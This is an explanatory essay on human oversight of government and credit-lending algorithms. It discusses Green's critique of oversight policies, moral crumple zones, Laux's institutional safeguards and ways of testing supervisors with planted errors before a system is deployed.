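The experiment also differs from supervision at work. The professionals received no feedback, could not question an applicant, and saw only twelve pairs, which is too few to reveal a pattern of discrimination. Nobody had assigned them to look for one. The results therefore apply more to people who make decisions with an AI's advice than to an auditor who compares hundreds of outcomes. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness,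 and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, takes a more favourable view of human judgment. It describes how bank staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with automated models, and argues that people are indispensable because real situations are often too complex for a model alone. The Joint Research Centre's experiment could not test this claim because it described each applicant with only six facts. A bank can test it by comparing its staff's decisions on complicated applications with the model's and tracking how the loans turn out.

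### Does requiring oversight excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, yet the policies make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

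Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly suggest that anyone who reads of a "human in the loop" should ask what effect that person has and what evidence supports it.

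When such an arrangement fails, the supervisor can become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

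Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that designers and managers had created the conditions for those mistakes and received less of the blame. Responsibility can be shared more evenly, as it was after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone at the time. According to the EDPS report, American investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did not do enough to ensure that the driver kept watch.

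If testing shows that an agency's clerks catch 14% of planted errors, the agency cannot easily blame one of them for missing the next real one. This may discourage some organisations from testing. For the same reason, the agency should not use the results to punish individual clerks, who would learn to override anything that looked like a test. The EDPS recommends looking for the root causes of failures, including the number of alerts and the design of the procedures.

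### Replies to Green

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The EDPS report sets out Laux's six principles. An organisation should justify its use of the system in a detailed report, limit how long people hold oversight roles, and involve several people or bodies in decisions. It should also give each body a narrow mandate, allow affected people to go to court, and publish how oversight works, including test results.

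Laux's proposal answers Green only if somebody acts on those results. Rotation and collective decisions do not help much if everyone shares a bias or works to the same targets. The EDPS raises this concern too, and Laux concedes that institutionalised distrust cannot guarantee a safe system.

Another reply is that Green's argument applies mainly to people who review single decisions. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a failure that escapes real-time oversight may still come to light in the systemic or compliance layer. But this is a reason to test every layer, since an organisation could otherwise excuse poor review of single decisions by pointing to audits that are just as poor.

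| Layer | Test at the agency | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Plant wrongful holds in the clerks' queues | Share that clerks release before the payment date |
| Systemic | Add 50 extra holds from one group to a copy of the daily statistics | Days until an analyst notices and an engineer starts work |
| Compliance | Submit a test report that the system is being used outside its permitted purpose | Days until someone with authority orders a suspension |

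Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing down who monitors what, when they should act and who they should tell. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two designated supervisors might each rely on the other. Planting an error that both supervisors see would show whether this happens.

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, defends human involvement as a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could do all the oversight. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear their case. That is a good reason to employ clerks who can listen and explain, but it does not show that the clerks catch errors, so an agency that relies on them for safety still has to measure how often they do.

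The most serious difficulty for Green's proposal is deciding what to compare the supervised system with. People who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did no better than chance. If an agency requires proof only for the new arrangement, it might keep an old one that does more harm. The agency should compare clerks alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases.

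The agency can test the supervision before deployment by running the system on current claims for a few weeks without letting it affect payments. Clerks would supervise the trial as they would the real system, and the trial would include planted errors. This would supply much of the evidence Green asks for. It would not settle how much harm is acceptable, and public review has a role in deciding that.

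### Approving, restricting or refusing deployment

Some systems should be rejected before anyone tests the supervision. The EDPS report argues that human oversight cannot repair a system that is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, and gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example of a system to reject outright. The same applies when the harm comes before the review. For example, if a system selects people for arrest, an officer who later releases an innocent person has not prevented the arrest.

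For other systems, the decision depends on how many errors would get past the supervisors. Suppose the agency decides to tolerate at most 20 uncorrected serious errors a year. The system makes 100, and the agency estimates from the test that supervisors catch between 8% and 22% of them. It should plan with 8%, because claimants would be harmed if it assumed too high a rate. It would then have to reduce the errors from 100 to 21 (21 × 0.92 ≈ 19), or raise the detection rate to at least 80% and confirm this with a new test. Until it does one of these, it should not deploy the system.

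A restriction is justified if it removes the errors that supervisors miss. If the clerks reliably catch wrongful holds on simple claims but not on claims from self-employed people, the agency can exclude those claims and repeat the calculation for the rest. It can also limit the system to making recommendations, although the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that recommendations can carry a bias too. Telling clerks to be more careful should not count as a restriction, because it doesn't change what they see or can do.

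The agency can approve the system if the remaining harm is tolerable at the low end of the detection range and no greater than under its current practice. Before approving it, the agency should also confirm that the slowest stop drill finished in time and that, according to the logs, clerks have the time and authority the rules require. The agency should state in the approval which version of the system and what workload it tested. If the provider updates the system or the agency doubles the number of files per clerk, the agency has to repeat the tests that the change affects. The agency should decide in advance which results would suspend the approval, and give the power to suspend it to someone whose budget does not depend on keeping the system running.
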